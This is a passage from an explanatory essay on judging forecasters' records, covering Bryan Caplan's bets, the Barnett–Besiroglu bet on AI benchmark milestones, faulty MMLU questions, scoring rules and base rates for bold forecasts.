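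Some of the bets also share a cause, so one piece of luck or insight can win several. Caplan bet Bob Murphy that US inflation would stay below 10% until 2016, and later bet someone else that it would not exceed 5% by the end of 2015. From 2013 on, if he won the second bet, he would almost certainly win the first. One economic recovery won him two bets on unemployment. If all 20 bets had come in ten pairs that always won or lost together, there would be only ten independent results, and the ratio against the 80% bettor would fall from 31 to 5.6. Caplan's list is more varied than that, which supports his remark about the variety of topics. A commenter in Econlib (2017) disagreed, saying that 14 wins on one subject would impress him more than one win on each of 14 subjects. He has a point if the judge is looking for an expert on that subject, but varied bets are better evidence of general judgement.

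### Winning by a month

In 2008 Caplan bet the writer Mark Steyn $100 at even odds that no EU country with more than ten million people would officially withdraw before 1 January 2020. Britain voted to leave in June 2016, and Steyn seemed to be claiming victory. Caplan (2016) thought Steyn would win but wouldn't pay yet, because the terms required an official withdrawal. He promised to pay as soon as Parliament voted to leave unilaterally or the EU removed Britain. After long negotiations, Britain left on 31 January 2020, a month after the deadline, so Steyn lost the bet.

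Readers of Bet On It disagreed about whether Caplan had won on a technicality. One argued that a loss would have been the technicality, because the real dispute was whether the EU was about to collapse, and it did not. Another said that one member leaving was a very bad proxy for collapse, and that both men had been overconfident in choosing it. The first reader seems right about the dispute, but Caplan's streak counts bets won under their written terms, and he very nearly lost this one under those terms.

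If Britain had left a month earlier, Caplan would have had 19 wins and one loss in January 2020. The ratio favoring a 95% bettor over an 80% bettor would have been 6.5 to 1 instead of 31 to 1, because a 95% bettor loses only a quarter as often. A judge can count the win, as the bet's terms require, and also recalculate the ratio with that bet as a loss. If the ratio changes a lot, as it does here, the perfect record is a fragile basis for a strong conclusion.

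Luck could also have cost him a bet he deserved to win. In 2011 he bet David Henderson that the share of young Americans enrolled at four-year colleges would not fall by more than a tenth in ten years. Henderson expected a fall because of student debt, campus politics and new ways to earn credentials. Henderson (2022) conceded, and said that if enrolment had fallen far enough for him to win, the cause would have been pandemic college closures, which neither of them had bet on.

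Gelman accepts that Caplan was lucky with the EU but is still impressed, since even 21 wins from 23 would be very good. He thinks Caplan's trick is "good judgment on what pitches to swing at". People bring Caplan strong, unrealistic opinions, and he turns them into bets with clear terms. On this view, much of what critics call selection is the skill itself. Many people can tell that a prediction is silly, but few can pick out 23 silly ones without once including a sound one.

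If Caplan offers to bet against a dramatic prediction, his record is a good reason to doubt the prediction. One of Gelman's readers advises anyone about to accept Caplan's terms to "think it through extra carefully". The record is weaker support for opinions he hasn't offered to bet on, because he won his bets on questions he had selected.

### The temperature bet with Yoram Bauman

The economist and comedian Yoram Bauman accepted Caplan's offer of a bet in 2014, and Caplan is almost certain to lose. They bet on the average global temperature over land and sea in 2015–2029, as measured by NOAA, the US government's weather agency. Caplan wins if it is no more than 0.05°C above the average for 2000–2014. Caplan asked for odds of 2 to 1, but Bauman was so confident that he gave 3 to 1, staking $1,000 against Caplan's $333.33. Alex Tabarrok took the same side as Caplan at 5 to 1, staking $200.

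Caplan therefore needed a 25% chance of winning to break even, and Tabarrok needed 17%. The international climate panel, the IPCC, had projected warming of about 0.2°C a decade. The midpoints of the two periods are 15 years apart, so at that rate the second would be about 0.3°C warmer than the first. Caplan and Tabarrok would win only if the world warmed at less than a sixth of the projected rate.

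Bauman publishes regular updates on his website, Stand-Up Economist. His 2026 figures are relative to the average for the twentieth century:

| | Temperature |
|---|---|
| Average for 2015–2025, the first 11 years | 1.01°C above |
| Level the 15-year average must exceed for Bauman to win | 0.68°C above |
| Average for 2026–2029 that would let Caplan and Tabarrok win | 0.25°C below |

For Caplan to win, the next four years would have to be about a degree and a quarter colder than the last eleven. In 2018 he said he wouldn't start worrying until 2025 or so, but by January 2020 a reader understood him to expect a loss. An undated Metaculus snapshot of 60 forecasts put his chance of winning at 0.1%.

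The bet also fits badly with Caplan's own account of his method. He bet on flat temperatures in 2014, when some people believed that warming had paused. But the long-run record showed decades of warming, so someone who distrusted recent news should probably have bet with Bauman.

A tally of settled bets leaves all of this out. The omission matters most when a bet can be won at any time but lost only at the end. In the unemployment bet with Cowen, Caplan could win in the first month that unemployment fell below 5%, but he could not lose until 2033. Bets like this put wins into the tally early and losses late. The bias can also run the other way. When Caplan bets that something won't happen, he loses on the day it happens but has to wait until the deadline to win. The temperature bet depends on a 15-year average, so it can't enter the tally before 2030, however clear the result, unless Caplan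 concedes.

Bauman proposed an "exploding bet", in which the stakes double every year until one side gives in, but Caplan declined. After ten doublings his stake would have been about $341,000, so he would surely have conceded years ago, ending his streak. The drawback of such terms is that a richer bettor could frighten a poorer one into conceding a bet that was still open.

A simple remedy is to give each open bet its current probability. Metaculus' *The Bryan Caplan Collection* (2024) has questions on many of them. At the time of one snapshot, Metaculus forecasters gave Caplan a 95% chance of winning a bet on college enrolment in 2025. In another, Metaculus had him at 75% to win a bet that his university will not mistreat him before 2031. With the temperature bet, that makes about 1.7 expected wins from three bets, and his 23 from 23 becomes roughly 24.7 from 26. The record would still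 be very good, but no longer perfect. His bet that no AI would earn A's on five of six of his exams by 2029 also looks lost, since GPT-4 got an A in 2023, according to Bet On It's *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*. (A loss on his doomsday bets would leave nobody to update the tally.)

### Scoring a list of bets

Counting wins, even after adjusting for the number of bets, ignores how hard the bets were. *The Prediction Archive* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes a database that uses AI to collect and grade public predictions. It ranks people by the Wilson score, a cautious estimate of their success rate that, for a given proportion of hits, rises with the number of predictions. Tabarrok was surprised to find himself the top-ranked individual, ahead of Caplan, who was more accurate but had made fewer predictions. At the usual 95% confidence level, someone with 20 hits from 20 predictions scores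 84%, while someone with 180 from 200 scores 85%. This is a sensible correction for small samples, but someone who correctly predicted 200 sunrises would outrank both. Tabarrok also warns that some of what the AI counts as predictions seem to be remarks about current events.

A better score uses an outside probability, meaning the chance that informed people would have given the bettor's side when the bet was made. A judge can score any list of bets this way:

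1. List every bet, including open, abandoned and unclear ones, and any known refusals.
2. Write down the break-even probability for each bet and an outside probability from the same date.
3. Treat bets that share a cause as one bet, or reduce the credit for the later ones.
4. Give credit for each win according to how unlikely outsiders thought it was, and subtract something for each loss.
5. Estimate what the open bets will probably add or subtract, and show that figure separately.

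Nintil's *A list of all my bets* lists a win, a loss to Robin Hanson over when daily COVID deaths would peak, a StarCraft bet with an unclear result, and an air pollution bet that both sides dropped because they had defined it too loosely. It also includes a cryptographic fingerprint of the text of one secret bet, so the blogger can't change the wording later without readers noticing. His win rate is much worse than Caplan's, but readers can see what happened to the bets that went wrong.

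For the second step, the best source is a market price or a public forecast from the time. Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, reports on a study of about a million resolved questions from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. Events that these platforms gave a p% chance happened about p% of the time, although the researchers found systematic errors in some important areas. If there was no market, the judge can use the base rate in data available at the time, or ask people who don't know the result. The estimate shouldn't rely on later information. Metaculus's 0.1% for the temperature bet reflects years of measurements that nobody had in 2014, so it helps to predict the result but can't be used to score Caplan's original decision.

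A bettor can earn only limited credit for a win. If outsiders gave his side a probability p, his probability for the win was at most 1/p times theirs, which is worth log₂(1/p) bits, even if he was certain of winning. A loss counts against him by at least a minimum amount if the break-even probability b is above p. If he cared only about money, he must have thought his chance of winning was at least b, so the outsiders' probability for the loss was at least (1 − p)/(1 − b) times his.

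The table applies this to six of Caplan's bets. A reader in Econlib (2016) asked why anyone would bet on Ted Cruz at even odds when a prediction market paid 10 to 1. Those market odds imply that Caplan's side had about a 91% chance of winning. The other outside probabilities are invented for illustration.

| Caplan's side | Break-even | Outside probability | Result | Credit in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
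| Ron Paul will not be president | 99.5% | 99% | Won | at most 0.01 |
| Ted Cruz will not be the 2016 Republican nominee | 50% | 91% | Won | at most 0.14 |
| No large country will leave the EU before 2020 | 50% | 90% | Won | at most 0.15 |
| Unemployment will fall below 5% by 2033 | 9% | 85% | Won | at most 0.23 |
| Petrol will cost $3 or less in 2018 | 50% | 40% | Won | at most 1.32 |
| Little or no warming | 25% | 5% | Almost certainly lost | −0.34 or worse |

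The five wins provide at most 1.9 bits of evidence, whereas a comparison with coin-flipping would have given up to five. The expected loss to Bauman reduces this to 1.5 bits, a ratio of about 2.9 to 1. The loss subtracts so little because Caplan took long odds and may have thought his chance of winning was only 25%. If he thought it was 60%, the loss subtracts 1.25 bits, which is most of the evidence from the wins.

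Most of the credit comes from the bet on petrol. One of Sumner's readers thought it was Caplan's most impressive bet, and remembered sensible people in 2008 predicting that petrol would stay above $4 from then on. If outsiders had given Caplan's side a 70% chance, the credit for it would fall from 1.3 bits to 0.5. Changing the Cruz figure from 91% to 95% would hardly matter. A judge with limited time should therefore look up what informed people thought about the few bets that might have gone against the forecaster, and use rough guesses for the rest.

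## Checking what a bet on AI benchmarks tests

Scoring a bet shows how well someone predicted the event that settled it, but that event may have little to do with what the two sides were arguing about. Bets about AI often have this problem because people argue about when machines will transform the world, then agree to settle the bet using benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems that researchers use to score and compare AI systems.

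An April 2022 LessWrong post gave more than a 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years, and urged leaders of the effective altruism movement to sound the alarm. Two AI forecasters, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, thought this was strongly overstated and offered to bet up to $1,000 against it. Barnett conceded within a year and published an account of what was wrong with his own bet.

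### The seven milestones

In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Barnett and Besiroglu listed seven things that should be easy for any system close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do. They bet that at most one of the seven would happen by the deadline.

| Milestone | What had to happen |
|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | An AI gets more than 80% right in every subject |
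| Very large training run | A lab trains one model with over 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or with computing that would cost $1 billion to rent |
| MATH, 12,500 problems from school competitions | An AI gets more than 90% right without a calculator |
| APPS, a set of programming problems | An AI solves more than 80% of the competition-level problems at the first attempt |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | An AI wins gold under the rules of the Christiano–Yudkowsky bet |
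| Dishwashing robot | A robot washes dishes and puts them away, less than 20% slower than a person and with errors in under 1% of tests |
| Tesla's self-driving | Tesla reports fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles |

They offered two deadlines. For 1 January 2026 they offered even odds, and Tomás B. staked $500 against their $500. For 1 January 2030 they asked for 3-to-1 odds, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against their $500. To break even on average, Tomás B. needed a 50% chance that at least two milestones would happen by the first deadline, and Helm-Burger needed a 75% chance that they would happen by the second. Barnett needed only a 25% chance of winning the later bet, and he said at the time that he expected to lose it.

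One reader complained that these odds didn't contradict the post. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who gave AGI a 30% chance should think them much more likely than that. But a 3-to-1 bet is worth accepting only if the chance of winning is at least 75%. Suppose a believer gives dangerous AI a 30% chance by 2030 and is sure that at least two milestones would come with it. To reach 75%, the believer must also think there is about a 64% chance of two milestones if dangerous AI doesn't arrive, since 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.64 is about 0.75. Someone could sincerely hold the 30% view and still decline the bet. Another reader doubted that the milestones would come with dangerous AI at all, because an AI might be able to take over every country without being able to wash dishes.

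### Minerva and the two concessions

MATH was the first milestone to look doubtful. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) had found that the best language model solved 6.9% of the problems and that larger models did no better. They calculated that if accuracy kept rising with model size at the same slow rate, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to reach even 40%. The largest model they tried had fewer than 10¹². They also gave 20 of the problems to six students. One who disliked mathematics got 40% and a three-time Olympiad gold medallist got 90%, so a threshold of 90% looked very demanding.

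Less than three months after the offer, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) reported in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* that Minerva, a Google model, scored 50.3%. They started with a general language model that scored 8.8%, and further training on mathematical web pages and research papers raised this to 33.6%. The rest of the gain came from having Minerva answer each problem 64 times and taking its most common answer.

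Barnett lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet, exactly his break-even probabilities. But he expected AGI only a few years sooner than before. He concluded that MATH had turned out to be easy and that language models were not surprisingly good at mathematics. A reader who expected to win the bet invited him to replace MATH with a test closer to what Barnett had meant to measure. Barnett declined, saying he knew of no other good test and wasn't keen to research one.

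Barnett's complaint deserves more respect than most losers' protests because he made it long before the deadline, blamed his own carelessness and promised to pay. But it was only half right, because Minerva's score was also an early sign of real mathematical ability. Three years later, AI won Olympiad gold on much harder problems.

By November 2022 Barnett thought he would probably lose the bet. That December he wrote in *Updating my AI timelines* that using ChatGPT had persuaded him that language models could reason more reliably than he had believed. He had also said that he didn't look forward to years of people declaring victory early, and he conceded on 16 March 2023. Besiroglu conceded on 23 December.

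### Which milestones AI had reached

Barnett and Besiroglu both conceded because of what they expected to happen. On the published evidence, AI had reached none of the seven milestones when either man conceded. GPT-4, released two days before Barnett's concession, averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but the bet required more than 80% in every subject. *Gemini* (2023), Google's report on its new models, compared the leading systems that December and put the best MATH score at 53.2%.

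By the first deadline, 1 January 2026, the position was this:

| Milestone | Reached? |
|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | Yes, in July 2025 |
| MATH | Almost certainly |
| Very large training run | Probably not |
| MMLU | No, largely because of faulty questions |
| APPS | No published score came close |
| Dishwashing robot | No known demonstration met the terms |
| Tesla's self-driving | Tesla had published no such figure |

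*HARP* (2024) lists a reported score of 86.5% on MATH for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and newer models that reason at length before answering later passed 90%. Some of their scores came from a sample of 500 problems, which the terms of the bet didn't mention, so an opponent could have disputed whether those scores counted.

The training run is harder to judge. Epoch AI estimates that xAI spent $490 million training Grok 4, using 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips at about $2 an hour. But the bet specified the lowest price charged by Google, Microsoft or Amazon. If that price was above about $4.07 an hour, before any adjustment for inflation, the same run would have cost more than $1 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the run used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, one two-thousandth of the bet's alternative threshold of 10³⁰.

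Barnett and Besiroglu therefore lost the 2026 bet under its written terms, but only narrowly, and not until the 2025 Olympiad. If OpenAI's and Google's models had each missed one more problem, only MATH would clearly have counted, and they could have claimed victory in a bet they had conceded in 2023. In early 2025, traders on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* still gave them an 8% chance. A judge should record a loss and note how close it was.

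### Barnett's own diagnosis

Two days before he conceded, Barnett went through the milestones one by one and wrote that he was shocked by his poor reasoning on almost all of them. He had judged MATH by what other people said about it, including its creators, and by the hard examples that people chose to show in blog posts. He looked at the full set of problems only after Minerva's result. He then estimated that about 80% of them were "plug-and-chug" exercises, which require a standard method and little insight. (A system that solved all of those would still need half of the rest to reach 90%.)

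Barnett also thought the old record of 6.9% had misled him because it came from a small model, GPT-2, and nobody had trained anything larger on the problems. That was not quite right, because Hendrycks and colleagues had also trained a version of GPT-3 almost nine times as large, which scored 5.6%. However, they had first given GPT-2 extra training on millions of mathematics exercises, which they couldn't do with GPT-3. Barnett was right to suspect that existing models could do much better than anyone had yet reported. When Lewkowycz and colleagues tested davinci-002, an OpenAI model that was already public, it scored 19.1%, nearly three times the published record.

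Barnett added on Manifold that simply extrapolating past trends would have shown he was likely to lose unless progress slowed a lot. Average MMLU scores were on track to exceed 90% within a few years. The computing used in the largest training runs was doubling every six months, fast enough to pass the threshold in time.

Those trends would have given him the right warning for the wrong reasons. AI probably failed to reach the MMLU and training-run milestones by 2026. The two it did reach were mathematical, and the published trend for MATH had suggested that AI would miss that one, because it would need 10³⁵ parameters. Better training data and repeated attempts broke that trend within 16 months. Anyone who extrapolates should therefore check several trends and ask what new methods could break each of them.

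Barnett also regretted the Tesla milestone. He had wanted it to represent human-level driving, but most people drive well over 100,000 miles in their lives, and he realised he hadn't worked out what human-level driving meant in numbers. He stood by only one of the seven milestones, the dishwashing robot.

### Two out of seven

Barnett's review of the separate milestones leaves out a weakness in the rule that joined them. Even if each of seven events is unlikely, two or more may well happen. If the events are independent and each has probability p, then

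P(two or more) = 1 − (1 − p)⁷ − 7p(1 − p)⁶

where the subtracted terms are the chance that none happens and the chance that exactly one does.

| Chance of each milestone | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|
| 10% | 15% |
| 20% | 42% |
| 23% | 50% |
| 30% | 67% |
| 34% | 75% |

Someone who thought each milestone had only a 23% chance by 2026 should have been indifferent to the even-money bet. At 34% each by 2030, the 3-to-1 bet was fair. A bettor could easily judge each of the seven milestones unlikely and accept a bet they were likely to lose.

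The milestones weren't independent, because faster progress in AI makes all of them more likely. Suppose there is a 25% chance of fast progress, and each milestone has a 50% chance if progress is fast and a 10% chance if it isn't. Each then has a 20% chance overall, as in the second row, but the chance of two or more falls from 42% to 35%. This improves the sceptic's odds a little, but 35% is still far more than most people would guess from a list of 20% events.

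The rule also ignores most of what forecasters get right. One reader, who worked with robots, expected none of the seven milestones by 2026, though with some hesitation about Tesla. Another expected all seven by 2024. On the count above, the first reader was right about five milestones and the second about two, yet the first would have lost the bet and the second would have won it. If we treat "no" as a 10% probability and "yes" as 90%, the first reader's Brier score for the start of 2026 is 0.24 and the second's is 0.58, where lower is better. A separate probability for each milestone would have shown which reader understood AI progress better.

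### How a score can differ from the ability

The MMLU milestone failed because of errors in the test. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had experts check 5,700 MMLU questions and estimated that 6.5% of the whole benchmark is faulty. Of the virology questions they checked, 57% had some error. About a third of the virology questions checked had the wrong official answer, so a model that always gave the right answer would score only about 67%. The best models of 2024 scored about 60% on the virology questions as published and over 90% on those without errors.

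To score more than 80% in virology, a model would have had to reproduce many of the mistakes in the official answers, most plausibly by memorising them. But the bet excluded models that had trained on the test questions. Barnett later criticised this milestone for being too easy, although he and Besiroglu had accidentally made it almost impossible.

Errors can also make a test too easy. *APPS* accepts a program if it gives the right output in a set of test cases, and a wrong program can pass if the cases are too few or too similar. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reports that, of 50 apparently correct solutions examined from one small model, 60% were wrong. The rate for the bet would probably have been lower, because the bet allowed only one try at each problem, while that model had up to 10,000 and so had many more chances to pass by luck.

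Despite this weakness, the best competition-level score on Papers With Code 2's *Code Generation on APPS* is 34.8%, from November 2024. Programming systems have improved a great deal since then, but developers have mostly moved to newer benchmarks such as LiveCodeBench. Barnett foresaw that he might still win if people stopped publishing results on his chosen tests. A benchmark is most likely to fall out of use when the best systems approach full marks or when researchers lose faith in it. When scores are close to full marks, faulty questions can also decide the ranking. In virology, one of Meta's Llama models rose from 16th place to joint first when Gema and colleagues counted only the sound questions.

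A model may also have seen the questions during training. Gema and colleagues found that on law and formal logic, some models matched the official answers at least as often on faulty questions as on sound ones, which suggests memorisation. Readers of the bet disagreed about whether this had happened with MATH. One cited evidence that it had, while another objected that changing the numbers in a problem, a common way to check for memorisation, can make the problem harder for people too. A third pointed out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did nearly as well on a new set of school arithmetic problems as on the well-known set it imitated.

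New problems are the best protection against benchmark scores that overstate a system's ability. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares two Google systems on the 2025 US olympiad and on newly written problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro, using a method that other researchers had designed for olympiad problems, scored 52.4% on the US olympiad but only 17.5% on the new problems. The version of Gemini that won olympiad gold scored 69.0% and 61.1%. The new problems may be somewhat harder, but that can't easily explain why one system fell by 35 points and the other by eight.

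Even when everyone trusts the score, they may dispute the bet's rules. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* records the slang "rulescuck" for someone who loses an otherwise far-sighted bet on a technicality. In March 2023 a reader thought a planned £900 million British supercomputer might count as the billion-dollar training run. Barnett answered that the money had to go into training one model, which greatly narrows the milestone. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about $5 billion worth of computing for research in 2024, but only about $500 million of it for final training runs.

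The physical milestones had similar problems. One reader imagined a largely unintelligent machine that could put dishes away safely using vibrating trays, rubber cones and an electromagnet. If there was a dispute, Barnett and Besiroglu planned to ask the lead author of the robot's paper or video whether the robot met the terms, but that person would have an incentive to say yes. Another reader asked why only Tesla's cars counted, when a rival such as Waymo might reach the milestone first.

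### High scores and economic effects

Even a benchmark with no flaws can test the wrong claim. Soon after making the offer, Barnett wrote that he saw "a huge gap" between AI doing well on a handful of benchmarks and AI reshaping the economy. He thought new laws, wars and other setbacks could delay the economic change for a long time. By March 2023, after two years of rapid progress, he had moved his median date for AI that scores very highly on college exams from about 2030 to 2025, and his median date for AI that radically transforms human life from about 2070 to 2047.

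The bet mostly tested the first kind of forecast, and Barnett was never confident about it, saying he had given himself just enough chance of winning to make the bet worthwhile. If that chance was 55% for the 2026 bet, he gave himself a 45% chance of losing, and even an opponent who was certain of winning outscored him by only 1.2 bits. The result provides much less evidence about when AI will transform the economy, because people on both sides of that question could expect high benchmark scores by 2026.

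Later experience partly supports his distinction. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* reports that models that learned to reason became far better at mathematics and programming but at first still couldn't book a flight or organise an event. It adds that by January 2026 many people thought this was changing, with the arrival of Claude Opus 4.5 and tools built around it. A forecaster therefore shouldn't assume that a gap between test scores and useful work will last long.

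Barnett's position has also changed. In *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* he represents the "short timelines" side, expecting US growth to pass 5% a year between about 2035 and 2040. His colleague Ege Erdil expects this between 2055 and 2060. A judge who remembered only that Barnett once lost a bet against short timelines would misunderstand both what he believed then and what he believes now.

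People who disagree about economic effects can bet on them directly, as the parties to the 2026 growth wager did. Remmelt and Marcus, in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, chose company revenues. Remmelt staked $5,000 against $25,000 that at least two of three figures would fall below set levels by the end of 2026: OpenAI's annual revenue, Anthropic's annual revenue, and Nvidia's quarterly revenue from data centres. Faulty test questions can't affect this bet, but its outcome is weak evidence of what AI can do, since a company may have an excellent model and still lose its customers to a cheaper rival.

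### A checklist and a live example

Most of these problems are visible before anyone stakes money. Someone who is writing a benchmark bet, or judging one afterwards, can check the following:

- **Claim:** Write down the belief in dispute, and ask what probability each side's view gives to the event. If the probabilities are close, the result will reveal little.
- **Questions:** Read a random sample of the test, and look for easy items and wrong official answers.
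- **Current ability:** Try the best existing models with good methods, because the published record may be out of date.
- **Trends:** Extrapolate more than one, and ask what could break them.
- **Combined rules:** If the bet joins several events, calculate the chance of the whole condition, and record a probability for each event.
- **Publication:** Name who must measure the result, and agree on what happens if they never do.
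- **Loopholes:** Settle in advance how to treat leaked questions, tools, repeated attempts, partial samples and corrected answers.

One example is Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026*, a play-money market open until 31 December 2026. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that each system can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Traders bet on whether the longest such time will exceed each of 18 thresholds, from 6 to 50 hours. In an undated snapshot, apparently from early in the year, they gave a 53% chance of exceeding 20 hours, a 34% chance of exceeding 24 hours and a 5% chance of exceeding 50 hours.

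The market separates rival views well. A trader who gave a 70% chance to a time of more than 24 hours would score 1.0 bits better than the market price if it happened and 1.1 bits worse if it didn't, whereas the Olympiad bet could reveal much only if AI won. Each threshold also has its own price, so nobody has to work out the odds of a combined rule. But one number settles all 18 thresholds, so a trader who wins on ten of them has made only one good forecast. The trend is also easy to check, since the best system at the start of the year had a time of 4 hours 49 minutes and reaching 20 hours would take about two doublings in twelve months.

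A weakness of the market is that only METR's published measurements count, so a powerful model that METR doesn't test before the deadline won't affect the result. METR's estimates also become very imprecise once systems can do nearly all of its tasks. The short resolution rule doesn't cover cases where METR publishes only a lower bound, or changes its tasks and revises an earlier figure, so two traders could agree about how capable AI had become and still disagree about who had won.

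The score is also an imperfect measure of useful work. The tasks mainly involve programming, and a system that scores 24 hours still fails half of the 24-hour tasks, which few employers would accept without careful checking. A trader who beats this market deserves credit for forecasting AI's progress on well-defined programming tasks, but a forecast about jobs or economic growth needs evidence from those areas as well.

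## Finding how often bold forecasters are right

A correct forecast, even on exactly the right question, can be weak evidence of the forecaster's skill, because many people make bold forecasts every year and some are right by luck. To judge how strong the evidence is, a reader needs the base rate, which is how often forecasts of that kind come true.

Suppose there are 1,000 forecasters, of whom 900 are careful and 100 are reckless. A careful forecaster makes a bold call in only 2% of years and is right half the time. A reckless one makes a bold call every year and is right 10% of the time. A typical year looks like this:

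| | Careful | Reckless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Bold calls | 18 | 100 | 118 |
| Right | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| Wrong | 9 | 90 | 99 |

Reckless people are a tenth of the forecasters but make 10 of the 19 correct bold calls, so someone who has just become famous for such a call is slightly more likely than not to be reckless. A correct bold call is still better evidence that a forecaster is careful than a wrong one, since 90 of the 99 people whose bold calls were wrong are reckless. But the 882 people who made no bold call that year are all careful.

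The winners' next bold calls are even less reliable than this suggests. All ten reckless winners will make another bold call the following year, while the nine careful ones will probably make none, so only about 11% of the winners' new calls will come true, compared with 16% of bold calls in general.

Waiting for a second hit doesn't help a judge who counts only hits. Over ten years, about 30 of the 1,000 forecasters will make two or more correct bold calls, and about 26 of them will be reckless. The judge can identify the reckless ones by their misses, since a reckless forecaster will have got about nine out of ten calls wrong in that time.

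These forecasters are reckless only if they presented their calls as likely or certain. If they gave their calls a 10% chance of being right when everyone else gave them 1%, their record is excellent.

### Denrell and Fang's study of economic forecasters

Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. They derive this from a mathematical model and compare it with two laboratory experiments and a survey of professional forecasters. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* summarises their reasoning. Extreme outcomes are rare, so people who use all the available information seldom predict them, while people who overreact to striking evidence predict them often and so are right about more of them.

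An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Two analysts forecast the sales of new products from market tests, and the errors in the tests are typically as large as the real differences between products. The best forecast is therefore halfway between a product's test result and the average for all products. The careful analyst forecasts this way, while the other uses each test result as the forecast. A blockbuster is a product that sells more than two standard deviations above average. If sales and errors both follow a bell curve, about one product in 44 is a blockbuster.

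| | Careful analyst | Overreacting analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Blockbusters that the analyst foresees | 6% | 64% |
| Blockbuster forecasts that come true | 61% | 18% |
| Average squared error (1 = always forecasting the average) | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The overreacting analyst foresees ten times as many blockbusters but is no more accurate overall than someone who ignores the tests and forecasts average sales for every product. A company that promoted whoever foresaw its last blockbuster would usually promote the wrong person.

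The survey data came from *The Wall Street Journal*, which regularly asks about 50 economists to forecast interest rates, inflation and other figures. Keohane (2011) reports in *That guy who called the big one?* that Denrell and Fang used the forecasts from July 2002 to July 2005 and counted a forecast as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average forecast. The economist with the most correct extreme forecasts, six, had the worst overall record. Denrell (2013) reports in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* that this economist's forecasts missed the actual figures by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the other economists.

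Denrell also describes Sung Won Sohn, who came first in the last period of the data. Sohn had visited a Californian company that couldn't make $250 jeans fast enough to meet demand, concluded that people had plenty of money, and forecast high inflation when most economists expected it to be low. He had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous periods.

The study covers only three years, and its extreme forecasts were often not very extreme. When the average forecast for inflation was 2%, a forecast of 2.4% qualified, which is a much milder claim than predicting a crash. A critic on the traders' website Daily Speculations reports a correlation of 0.53 between forecasters' success with extreme outcomes and their average error. That correlation accounts for just over a quarter of the differences in error between forecasters, so some people who called extreme outcomes must have had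 decent records.

The critic also objects, correctly, that the method partly builds in this correlation, since anyone who often forecasts far from the average will make large errors whenever the outcome is ordinary. But that is the effect Denrell and Fang set out to describe. A more serious problem is that their measure, as the critic quotes it, is the share of extreme outcomes that a forecaster predicted, not the share of the forecaster's extreme predictions that came true. For the overreacting analyst, the first figure is 64% and the second is 18%, and a judge weighing a new bold claim needs the second.

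Denrell says he chose this survey because its forecasters had no incentive to be optimistic, but they may have had other incentives. Mitchell and Pearce, who studied interest rate and exchange rate forecasts from the same panel, found signs that independent economists made more radical predictions than those employed by financial institutions. Some may have been trying to get noticed. Mitchell and Pearce also found that most of the panel couldn't beat a random walk, which predicts that a rate will stay at its current value. The cautious economists may therefore have done better mainly by staying close to the average, without knowing much more than the bold ones.

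In other fields, bold forecasts do better. Klement's *Catching up with contrarians* describes research on analysts who forecast individual companies' results. The research counts a forecast as bold if it moves away from both the consensus and the analyst's own previous forecast. Bold forecasts had an average error about five percentage points lower than the others. An analyst who suddenly breaks with both has probably learned something new about the company, while someone who is always far from the consensus may just tend to exaggerate.

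*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025), a larger study, looked at forecasts of the results of 100 research projects. More confident forecasters were less accurate, but people who were accurate about one study tended to be accurate about others too. So success can reveal skill, and Denrell seems to accept this, since he calls Nate Silver a good predictor. His data still support ignoring one or two spectacular hits until someone has counted the misses.

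### Dan Luu's review of well-known futurists

Economists forecast a few months ahead, but many contrarian claims concern the next few decades. In 2022 the programmer Dan Luu checked how accurate such long-range predictions had been. He used Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing the people himself, and kept those with predictions that he could find and that had passed their deadlines. He graded each prediction as written, so a technology that arrived ten years late counted as a miss. He left out statements that something "may" happen, because nothing could prove them wrong.

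Only three of the eight futurists he reviewed had made enough clear predictions to receive a meaningful score:

| Futurist | Predictions graded | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil | A list on Wikipedia | 7% |
| Michio Kaku | The first part of *Visions* (1997) | 3% |
| Patrick Dixon | *Futurewise* (1998) | 10% |

Most of Alvin Toffler's and John Naisbitt's predictions were too vague to grade. The other three forecasters had made few predictions that anyone could check yet, and Luu found that hardly any of those were correct.

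Kurzweil's score is the most striking because an associate, Peter Diamandis, had cited the same list as proof that Kurzweil was right 86% of the time. Luu counted 4 correct predictions out of 59, or 7 out of 62 if he included some doubtful ones. The four were rather safe predictions, such as that no great economic collapse would stop growth and that cochlear implants would be in wide use by 2019. Kurzweil's success rate for bold predictions alone must therefore have been below 7%.

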